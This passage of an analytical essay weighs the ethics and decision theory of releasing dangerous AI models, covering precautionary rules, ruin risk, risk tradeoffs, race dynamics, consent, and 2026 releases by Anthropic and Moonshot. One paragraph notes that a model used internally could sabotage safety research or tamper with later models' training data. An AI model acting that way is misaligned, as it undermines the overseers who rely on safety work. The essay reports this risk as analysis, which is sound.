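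The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This may be true if the gain is money, but new drugs would save lives, and a catastrophe would destroy the same kind of good. The condition is easier to meet if the chooser is humanity as a whole, which can expect to survive for some time without superintelligence. But this assumes that humanity's survival has value beyond the lives of people now alive, which a strict person-affecting view rejects.

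Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin supports a precaution only if it makes the worst outcome less bad. A developer that withholds its model while a rival releases an equally dangerous one may achieve very little. A worldwide halt would do more, but holding AI back also has dangers.

The worst outcome also seems realistic enough in both decisions. A model that knows biology could plausibly help someone make a pathogen. The route from superintelligence to extinction is more speculative, but many experts assign extinction a probability far too high for it to count as a fantasy.

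Together, the conditions fit a worldwide decision about superintelligence better than the release of one medical model. Steel objects that the conditions make decisions too easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, it is justified under nearly every decision rule, so such cases don't help with harder decisions. Sunstein sees serious problems with maximin when avoiding the worst case is itself costly or risky, or would eliminate large benefits or "miracles". Advanced AI may well be such a case, because many people hope it will cure most diseases.

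Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 criticized maximin as too pessimistic. Regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got by choosing otherwise. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies both rules to Bostrom's figures for the years of life an average person now alive can expect.

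| Choice | If a launch would succeed | If a launch would fail | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch superintelligence | 1,400 years | 0 years | 0 years | 40 years |
| Never launch | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years | 1,360 years |

Philosophers have proposed both maximin and minimax regret as versions of the precautionary principle, but maximin recommends never launching, while minimax regret recommends launching. For a choice like this, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that success and failure are equally likely, which is not very cautious. If future generations count, minimax regret recommends against launching, because the loss from a failed launch would then be far greater than what people now alive could gain from a successful one.

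*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) takes a middle course, basing precaution on people's wish to avoid risk and allowing worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. The earlier rule that squares the probability of a good outcome is a mild example. Using higher powers makes the rule more cautious, and it approaches maximin as the power increases.

### Steel's consistency and efficiency

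Steel's own version of the principle has three adjustable parts: a harm to avoid, the evidence needed before anyone acts, and a precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two requirements for these parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

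Suppose a government applies the precautionary principle whenever a decision could plausibly lead to any loss of life. This version recommends withholding the medical model, because someone might use it to make a pathogen, but also recommends against withholding it, because patients might die without the drugs. It therefore fails the consistency test, and Sunstein's objection fully applies to it.

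If the government instead defines the harm as the death of a tenth of humanity, a delay in ordinary drugs no longer qualifies, and the contradiction disappears. The contradiction could return if the model might also be essential for stopping a natural pandemic. Under Steel's method, the government would then require stronger evidence, such as tests showing that the model helps people make pathogens, until the principle supports only one side. Both dangers may meet any standard the government sets, in which case this version of the principle gives no answer.

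Efficiency would then rule out some bans. If supplying the model only to approved laboratories met the safety target with a smaller overall loss than withholding it, the government should choose that. The value of the drugs can affect the choice among precautions that meet the target, but it can't justify missing the target. Steel's principle is therefore close to weighing benefits against harms within a limit set by the safety target. It does not specify how strict the target should be.

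### Repeated risks of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues accept cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. They reserve the precautionary principle for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. They argue that a society that keeps accepting small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined, so people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

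If each gamble has an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* gambles is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 gambles is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of ruin is therefore about 63%, the figure given earlier for a thousand releases. It is 9.5% after 100 gambles, about 50% after 693 and more than 99% after 5,000.

The result depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the first release carries a 0.1% risk and better safeguards make each later release 10% less risky than the last, the total risk never exceeds 1%, no matter how many follow. If each release instead funds a more dangerous model, ruin comes sooner than the formula predicts.

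AI releases resemble independent gambles when each model has new abilities and new safeguards that could fail in their own way, but not when a single unknown fact determines whether all of them are safe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a whole family of models shares a serious flaw, and that each release of a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of any single release is again 0.1%, but the risk of a thousand releases is only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the flaw doesn't exist. Twenty releases without a catastrophe would reduce the probability of the flaw from 1% to about 0.12%.

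That reassurance is weaker if the harm is delayed, for example because attackers need years to learn how to use a model. Taleb and colleagues warn that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next round safe. Even a single release can be a repeated gamble if the model's weights are public, because every future attacker can use them. Building superintelligence is closer to a single gamble, so the case against it depends mainly on the size of that one risk.

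Repeating the risk doesn't refute full netting on its own terms. Suppose each of the thousand independent releases would prevent ten million deaths and the population stays the same size. The series would be expected to prevent about 6.3 billion deaths and cause about 5.2 billion, so a consistent believer in full netting would accept it. A series of apparently modest decisions can therefore commit such a person to a 63% chance of extinction, which many people will take as a reason to reject full netting.

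Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm of ruin is infinite, so no finite benefit can offset any chance of it. This is less convincing, because withholding AI leaves some chance of ruin from other causes, such as nuclear war. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, and the argument could not be used to choose between them. Their distinction between local and global harm is more useful. People can learn from mistakes that stay local, which favours releasing a model to a few hospitals before making it available everywhere.

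They apply their principle to genetically modified crops. They reject the argument that the crops are worth the risk because they could prevent famine, and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is fair if, as they believe, there are safer ways to feed people. It is less fair when applied to a patient who has no other prospect of a cure.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

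During climate negotiations in 1991, a representative of small island states warned against waiting for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues see the same danger with AI, and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate its existential risk. They cite a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that states' duty of care applies when evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also want developers to prove that a system is safe before selling it, since developers have most of the relevant information.

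Druzin and colleagues want to reverse the burden of proof, but they acknowledge that this lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to interpret precaution as reversing the burden, and a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized the principle as general law. The standard Druzin and colleagues propose would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the potential harms. Since nobody fully understands how large models work, this would in practice be a ban.

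*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more practical approach, in which developers present a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) and governments decide how much harm is acceptable and employ people who can check the argument. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers now choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. Placing the burden of proof on developers achieves little if they also decide whether they have met it.

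Opponents of precaution argue that AI's benefits are much more certain than its dangers. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who in 2022 contrasted "the certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of consensus about existential risk. He wanted regulators to wait until they knew more. Expecting large benefits from AI in general is reasonable, but this doesn't show that any particular release will bring them, and a lack of consensus about the risk doesn't mean the risk is small.

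A more recent criticism comes from *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which concerns precautions to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. If a principle applies only above some probability, people can't apply it with confidence unless they can tell whether a case is above that threshold. The same problem arises for catastrophic risk, where serious estimates range from well below a threshold such as 1% to well above it.

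The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) favours rules that produce the missing evidence, such as mandatory risk assessments and staged releases. It answers the objection that these rules would burden developers by arguing that the largest developers have already publicly committed to such practices.

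Ordinary expected-value reasoning can also justify waiting for evidence. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a choice people can reverse has extra value if they may learn more later. Take the family of models with a 1% chance of a shared flaw, and suppose a year of safe, limited use would reveal the flaw nine times out of ten. Postponing full release for that year would reduce the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, preventing 7.4 million expected deaths. Even a developer who believed in full netting and measured everything in lives should wait, unless immediate full release would prevent more than about one in eight of the world's deaths that year.

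## The risks of not deploying

Waiting a year for evidence can make one disaster less likely but another more likely, and the break-even rule leaves out this added danger. During that year, the medical model might have helped researchers stop a natural pandemic, and a model good at finding software flaws might have helped hospitals fix theirs before criminals attacked.

### Trading one risk for another

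In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener proposed a way, often called risk-risk analysis, to compare the dangers on both sides of such a choice. The *target risk* is the danger a precaution is meant to reduce, and a *countervailing risk* is a danger the precaution creates or makes worse. Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* describes one of the book's examples, American fuel-economy rules, which led to smaller cars that burned less fuel but protected people less in a crash.

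Graham and Wiener distinguish four types of risk tradeoff, according to whether the kind of harm changes and whether different people bear it. The table gives a possible AI example of each.

| Type of trade | Harm | People at risk | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Withholding a model prevents an engineered pandemic but leaves the world less prepared for a natural one |
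| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Withholding a model prevents a pandemic but leaves the public more exposed to cyberattacks |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A developer gives a security tool only to large companies, so criminals attack small ones |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Withholding a model protects the public from a pathogen but deprives cancer patients of new drugs |

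Regulators often overlook the risks of their own restrictions, especially when these fall on scattered groups or outside the regulator's responsibilities. An AI regulator could easily make this mistake. If it allows a model that helps someone start a pandemic, everyone will know, but if it blocks a model that would have led to a new drug, nobody can identify the patients who died for lack of it.

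After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data from power plants to show that mostly coal power and imported electricity replaced it. The paper estimates the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

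In Japan, the shutdown of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less in winter. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) estimate that the higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. They count a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and about 1,232 from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution that created a new risk.

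Closing reactors could only prevent future accidents, so this comparison shows that the shutdown was deadly but not that it was a mistake. If another accident would have killed about as many people as the last one, the shutdown saved lives overall only if it prevented at least one every four years. Serious reactor accidents have been far rarer than that, so the shutdown does seem to have been a mistake. A regulator considering a delay to AI should likewise compare the deaths the delay would cause with the deaths it would prevent, though both numbers are forecasts.

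Companies that dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its side effects. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener is almost sure that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm, and he accepts that people had overstated some of the side effects. A regulator who counts both the risks a rule reduces and the risks it creates can end up supporting a strict rule as easily as a lax one.

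### When the benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe

Countervailing risks provide the best argument for like-for-like netting. Suppose there is a 1% chance over the next decade that a pandemic unrelated to the medical model kills a tenth of humanity. The model adds a 0.1% chance of an equally deadly pandemic, but it also speeds up vaccine research enough to cut the original risk to 0.7%. Releasing it therefore lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.8%. Someone who would never exchange lives for revenue can accept this, because the benefit and the harm are both measured in pandemic deaths. Even someone who rejects all netting has to explain why the world should accept the higher risk. They could answer that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, but that is harder to defend when withholding the model is expected to result in more deaths.

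This argument works only if the two harms are the same. Suppose a pathogen made with the model's help would kill everyone, while the pandemic the model might prevent would kill a tenth of humanity. A 0.1% chance of the first would mean as many expected deaths as a 1% chance of the second. The model would then have to eliminate that 1% risk entirely just to break even, and anyone who gives weight to future generations would still refuse to deploy it.

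A developer might also claim that its revenue saves lives, because richer people tend to live longer. Wiener treats this as separate from countervailing risk. In a hospital, a drug's side effects are different from the harm done when money spent on one patient is not available for another. If developers could count all income as lives saved, like-for-like netting would permit nearly everything that full netting does. Supporters of like-for-like netting therefore need to limit it to fairly direct effects, such as vaccines or repaired software, even though a life saved by higher income is worth just as much.

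The argument is hardest to apply when the same tool helps both defenders and attackers. HLTH (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that requests that are useful when they come from security professionals and biologists could be dangerous when they come from malicious users. For example, a piece of software might have 100 serious flaws, of which attackers can currently find five. If a developer releases a tool that lets both sides find all 100, and defenders repair 90 before attackers exploit them, attackers can then use ten flaws instead of five, despite the 90 repairs. If defenders had received the tool first and repaired 98 flaws before attackers had anything similar, only two would have remained.

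Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and repairs can lag far behind, so a developer can't count every flaw its model finds as a reduction in risk. The delay may be worse in biology, because a software company can distribute a repair within days, while a vaccine needs months of testing and manufacture. Pandemic defence is a good reason to give a powerful biology model to vaccine researchers, but a much weaker reason to give it to everyone.

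### Waiting while other dangers continue

Delaying superintelligence involves the same kind of trade-off on a larger scale. Delay gives more time for safety research but leaves humanity exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other AI systems. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might protect humanity from those dangers.

A simple timing model compares the two. Let *b* be the background extinction rate, meaning the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity before the launch, and let *s*(*t*) be the chance that a launch in year *t* goes well. A failed launch kills everyone, and a successful one removes all further danger. The chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch then succeeds is

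exp(−*bt*) × *s*(*t*)

Waiting raises this chance as long as

*s*′(*t*)/*s*(*t*) > *b*

where *s*′(*t*) is the yearly increase in the chance of success. In other words, humanity should wait while the relative gain in safety is greater than the background risk.

Suppose a launch today has a 90% chance of success, and research is raising that chance by half a percentage point a year. The relative gain from waiting a year is 0.5/90, or 0.56%. If the background risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait. Launching now would be justified only if that risk were above 0.56% a year, which amounts to a 43% chance of extinction over a century.

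Cutting a 10% risk by half a percentage point removes 5% of it. If research keeps removing 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to *b*/(*b* + 0.05), or about 2%, where *b* is the yearly risk of human extinction during the wait. Reaching that level takes 33 years and raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 90% to 95%, including the risk from waiting. Bostrom's simple model has almost the same formula, but uses the rate at which individuals die instead of *b*. At the same pace of research, the best time to launch under his model is when the risk is 32%. The timing model gives no weight to the people who die of old age during the 33 years, which most people would find hard to accept.

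If the background risk never falls, then under the model it is always better to launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, because extinction is otherwise certain in the long run and launching offers some chance of escape. This assumes that only superintelligence can make the world safer. Vaccines and arms control could also lower the background risk, and if they lowered it fast enough, humanity might do better to keep waiting.

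Governments may use a different value of *b* from the one that applies to humanity. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war destroying its country, and cares only about that country, would launch the AI as soon as the risk of an AI catastrophe fell to about 17%. A published safety technique that cut this risk from 25% to 15% could therefore prompt the government to launch immediately, even though humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 2%.

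### "Others will build it anyway"

Waiting also gives a less careful rival time to launch first. Suppose the chance of this is 2% a year, and that it would cut humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 50%. The expected loss from waiting is then 2% of 40 percentage points, or 0.8 points a year, which is more than the half point that safety research gains. A careful developer who accepts these figures should launch now, even though a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

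Developers make a similar argument about releasing ordinary models, and some have written versions of it into their safety policies. They argue that if a rival already offers attackers nearly the same help, withholding a model barely changes the risk and only gives the rival more customers. The argument is sound in some cases, since withholding a model may achieve almost nothing when anyone can download the weights of an equally capable one.

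Every developer can use this argument at once. Suppose that a certain level of help with making pathogens creates a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe once any company offers it, and that further companies add nothing. If ten companies offer it, each can correctly say that its own marginal risk is zero, given what the other nine are doing. Yet there would be no risk if all ten held back. The same happens with superintelligence when two developers each regard the other as the careless one. Both would prefer to wait until the risk was lower, but each has a reason to launch at a 10% risk because the other is hurrying.

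The argument is also weaker when the rival's model does not yet exist. A company that releases a dangerous model six months before anyone else could is responsible for at least those six months of exposure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute that models with downloadable weights are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a leading developer holds back, the delay may therefore last only a few months, which is enough time to repair a lot of software but not to develop and distribute most vaccines. An early release may also prompt rivals to hurry, and the developer would then have helped create the competition it cites as an excuse.

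A developer who believes that rivals would create the same risk anyway should also accept that they would soon provide most of the benefits. This argument gives the developer a good reason to seek a binding agreement that covers its rivals, and a much weaker reason to release a model to everyone.

### Between release and refusal

Developers usually have options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it completely. Suppose the medical model's drugs would prevent 60 days' worth of the world's deaths, against the 48 days' worth expected from its risk. Full release would then pass the break-even test by 12 days. But suppose the developer could get 80% of the benefit with 10% of the risk by supplying the model only to vetted laboratories. The benefit would then be 48 days and the expected harm about 5, for a net gain of 43 days. Extending access to everyone else would add 12 days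 of benefit and 43 days of expected harm.

Even someone who thinks benefits can fully offset risks should therefore restrict this model. Full release is justified only if the benefits it adds over the best restricted release outweigh the risk it adds. The percentages are assumptions, but benefits and risks often come from different users, since few drug developers want to start a pandemic.

Wiener calls an option "risk-superior" if it reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risk. By 1997, passenger airbags in American cars had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults, while a "smart" airbag could save more adults and kill fewer children. Developers took three intermediate approaches with AI models in 2026, but none was as good a solution as a smart airbag, because each gave up some benefit and left some risk.

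On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It gave the model to selected organizations, including Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services, under a programme to secure critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* says the aim is to give defenders a "head start". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) considered the restriction necessary and noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

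For two months, the restriction denied ordinary customers a model that, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was better than Anthropic's previous one at most things, but it let defenders begin repairs before attackers had the same tool. Organizations outside the programme did not get the tool, so some of the danger may have moved to them.

Limiting the release to certain customers did much less to reduce the risk that the model itself might act against people's wishes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) leaves out dangers from external use because the release was limited, but Anthropic's own staff were using the model heavily and often gave it considerable autonomy. It could still, for example, have sabotaged safety research or tampered with the training data of later models. Anthropic rated this overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".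 For a much more capable system, use inside the company could be the main danger, and a limited release would then offer little protection.

In June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has filters that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned to give vetted biologists access.

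Most people lost little, since the filters left more than 95% of sessions unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. But the other sessions may include much of the biomedical research that people cite as the main reason to release such models. In the models' system card, Anthropic (2026) says that it put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner, so the filters probably blocked many harmless requests. This mostly hurt researchers who could not get vetted access.

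The filters reduced the model's ability to help with cyberattacks to roughly that of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic judged that the filters were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Anthropic also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups develop biological weapons. The filters make that help harder to get, but Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state could still have a significant chance of getting it, for example by stealing the weights. General release also brought back risks that the limited release had excluded, such as the model undermining decisions within major governments.

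Fable 5 also has filters against requests for help building competing language models. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers whose models pose similar risks but might lack similar safeguards. The filters are one of the few measures that address the race between developers as part of a release's risk. They also protect Anthropic's business, so they are weak evidence of how much the company would give up to slow the race.

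The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the model's weights. Filters like Anthropic's are of little use once people can run and modify a model on their own computers. Moonshot instead removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and exercises, while keeping general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

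The loss of 9.5 percentage points affects defenders as well as attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also somewhat worse at helping with these inspections. The reduction in risk was also modest, because the model could still do most of the tasks, whereas its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of them.

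Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it pointed out that its model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also reported that an open model from its rival DeepSeek had scored higher, at 85.7%. Both comparisons are versions of the argument that others will build it anyway. The comparison with DeepSeek is fair because nobody can recall either model, but the comparison with closed models is less convincing because their developers can monitor users, block accounts and add safeguards later. If every open developer followed Moonshot's rule, open models could become as dangerous as the best closed ones within months, even if no single release extended the frontier.

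## Consent and the distribution of risk

When a company decides how to release a model, it also decides for people who will never use it. The break-even rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. In the earlier case, the medical model's drugs would prevent 60 days' worth of the world's deaths, against 48 days' worth expected from its risk. Even if all of that benefit went to the richest quarter of humanity because only they could afford the drugs, full netting would still favour release. On average, people in that quarter would get a 0.5% lower chance of dying in return for a 0.1% risk. The other 6.15 billion people would bear the same 0.1% risk without any benefit and without having been asked.

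In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) gives the example of a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Venting is expected to kill ten people, so a manager who minimizes expected deaths has to send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because sending the repairman would be unfair to him. A risk of extinction is different, since it falls on everyone at once. The unfairness in the AI case lies mostly in who gets the benefits and who makes the decision.

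### The compensation test

Welfare economics has a standard test for changes that help some people and hurt others. Under this test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners *could* fully compensate the losers and still be better off. If a new airport is worth $500 million to passengers and costs its neighbours $300 million in noise and lost property value, it passes, even if the neighbours receive nothing. Defenders of the test usually argue that people who lose from one project will gain from others, and that governments can use taxes to reduce the remaining unevenness.

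Neither defence works for extinction, because there would be no later projects, no taxpayers and nobody left to compensate. Even after a smaller catastrophe, no payment could compensate the people it killed.

Economists avoid this problem by pricing the risk beforehand. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is valued at $10,000 per person, or $82 trillion for the whole world, more than half of a year's global output. The true figure would be much lower, because poor people would accept less money for the same risk, but this makes it cheaper to endanger poorer people. And a developer that shows its benefits exceed the price of the risk, but pays nobody, has not obtained anyone's agreement.

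### A right not to be put at risk

Many people would say that a company has no right to endanger others for its own purposes, whatever the total benefit. In 1974, the political philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of death must be before someone may impose it on others, if killing them violates their rights. If no risk is small enough, nobody may drive through a town, because every driver slightly raises the residents' risk of death.

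Nozick was unconvinced by the obvious solution, which is to stop applying the right to risks below some probability. The tradition he was discussing holds that "stealing a penny or a pin or anything from someone violates his ...", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) quotes him. People who recognize no minimum size of harm have no obvious reason to recognize a minimum probability. This is a good argument that a theory of rights cannot set that minimum by itself, but a society could still choose one on other grounds.

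Hansson, who later developed his view in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but allows other considerations to override it. He tests several rules for when they can. Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would let a company endanger one person to benefit another. Requiring a benefit to each person exposed would forbid nearly all traffic, since you don't benefit from a stranger's driving.

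Drivers can, however, exchange risks. You are allowed to endanger me by driving because I am allowed to endanger you in the same way. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. A family might live near a factory whose products it doesn't use, and use the products of a distant factory that pollutes other people's air. Such a system could still give one class most of the benefits and another class most of the dangerous jobs, so Hansson also requires fairness. A person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

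Drivers impose similar risks on one another, and they need licences and insurance, which they can lose. AI development doesn't yet work this way. A few companies impose the risk on 8.2 billion people, most of whom impose nothing comparable in return. A developer could reply that AI is part of a much older exchange, in which people everywhere have put up with the dangers of new technology and have received vaccines, electricity and cheaper food. That is true, and it probably justifies many ordinary risks from AI. It is less persuasive for a risk of extinction, because the exchange works only if it lasts long enough for people who lose at one time to gain at another.

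Developers and governments could make the exchange fairer by guaranteeing poor countries cheap access to the new drugs, which would give the 6.15 billion people in the opening example something for their risk. Hansson's rule therefore allows benefits to offset risks, but requires that they be weighed separately for each person. A developer would have to explain why a farmer who lives far from any hospital should bear the risk, and could not do so by citing the size of the world's total gain.

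### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists also consider people one at a time. In their theory, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a large loss to one, so a contractualist would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

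Contractualists disagree about what each person may object to when outcomes are uncertain. One group considers a person's prospects before the act, and the other considers what people actually suffer afterwards. For example, a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect can improve every child's prospects, but the parents of a child who dies have a much stronger complaint than anyone else.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) puts numbers on a similar example from the philosopher Johann Frick, who favours judging by prospects. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second leaves 99.9% of them completely healthy and fails in the rest, who die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99. Frick would choose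 it, because a doctor could truthfully tell every family that it was the best choice for their child. Someone who judges by outcomes would choose the first, because with the second some child will almost certainly die, which is worse than having a paralysed leg.

Rüger argues that Frick's approach gives too much weight to ignorance about who will be harmed. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or slightly disfigure the other 25. If everyone can see that Zeta is the one who would die, then on Frick's view she should be spared. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one shot, and the killing gives everyone better prospects than the disfigurement would. The killing leaves one person dead whether or not the boxes are opaque, so it is hard to see why not knowing who will die should make it acceptable.

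The two approaches differ less when a release would kill either everyone or nobody. With the second vaccine, about a thousand children are expected to die so that the others can keep the use of both legs, but if the medical model led to extinction, no survivors would benefit at the victims' expense. Rüger thinks that people who judge by outcomes should also consider how likely each outcome is. If they do, everyone's objection is to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, as it is for Frick. The approaches diverge again for smaller catastrophes. A 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity gives each person a 0.1% risk of death, but there is a 1% chance that the release kills somebody.

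Both approaches have difficulty with the patients who need the new drug. Someone who will certainly die without it has a stronger individual claim than anyone who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk. If claims never add up, the developer should release the model to save that one patient, despite 8.2 million expected deaths. Contractualists can answer that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them, but it would have to be about a thousand times worse to reverse the result. Frick accepts that judging only by the strongest claim goes too far in such cases, and would also consider the total loss of life. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) also argues against the most popular versions of both approaches, holding that preventing a small risk to many people should sometimes come first. It therefore seems unavoidable to add up some claims across people, even for those who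 began by rejecting the idea.

The case for going ahead is much stronger if everyone faces the same small risk and everyone gains. A 1 in 1,000 risk of death shortens even a newborn's life expectancy by less than a month. If a model carried that risk but otherwise added a month to everyone's life expectancy, everyone could expect to live longer on balance, and the developer could defend the release to each of them. Bostrom makes a similar argument when he claims that nearly everyone alive would gain from a launch of superintelligence.

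This defence has two demanding conditions. Each person must gain, so a high average is not enough, and release must be better for each person than every alternative. In the earlier example, supplying the medical model only to vetted laboratories had a much larger net benefit than full release. If those benefits reached everyone, anyone could reasonably ask why the developer had not chosen the safer option.

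Improving someone's prospects is different from getting their permission. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking does wrong even if the operation was a good idea. Better prospects also do not settle what the developer owes to people who end up being harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging risks by people's prospects fails to explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

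### Absolute prohibitions

People who think that no benefit can justify a real risk of catastrophe might prefer an absolute rule against killing innocent people. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply such a rule when nobody knows whether an act will break it. If the rule forbids any act that might break it, it forbids almost everything, including criminal trials, since courts sometimes convict the innocent. If it forbids only acts that are certain to break it, it almost never applies. The third option is to forbid acts whose chance of breaking the rule passes some threshold, such as 10%.

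The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's objection to risk thresholds. In their example, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting. You may shoot a murderer but never an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. If you may shoot whenever the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 11.6%, so you may not shoot both. Evaluating each shot separately avoids this result, but then you may kill both skiers with two bullets and not with one bullet that passes through both.

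The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to each potential victim. Neither skier has more than a 6% chance of being wrongly killed, so neither has a complaint. This works for the skiers because they are different people, but successive AI releases endanger the same people. The threshold therefore has to cover all releases together, as with the cut-offs for very small probabilities. But then a company can't know whether its own release is acceptable without knowing what its rivals are doing.

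The threshold also needs a justification. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from the principle that people should not choose an option when another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. In the simplest cases, this principle rules out an act once the chance that it breaks an absolute rule reaches 50%. A 50% threshold is useful to someone who can't remember whether they made a promise, but it is far too lenient for a risk of extinction.

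Another method limits how much good an act can be credited with. Suppose saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Saving lives could then never justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives could justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. If the killing counted as −1,000,000, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 in 10,000. Making an absolute prohibition usable in this way leads to something close to netting under a limit. However, someone has to choose the numbers, and the method includes no rule for deciding who.

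### Asking the people at risk

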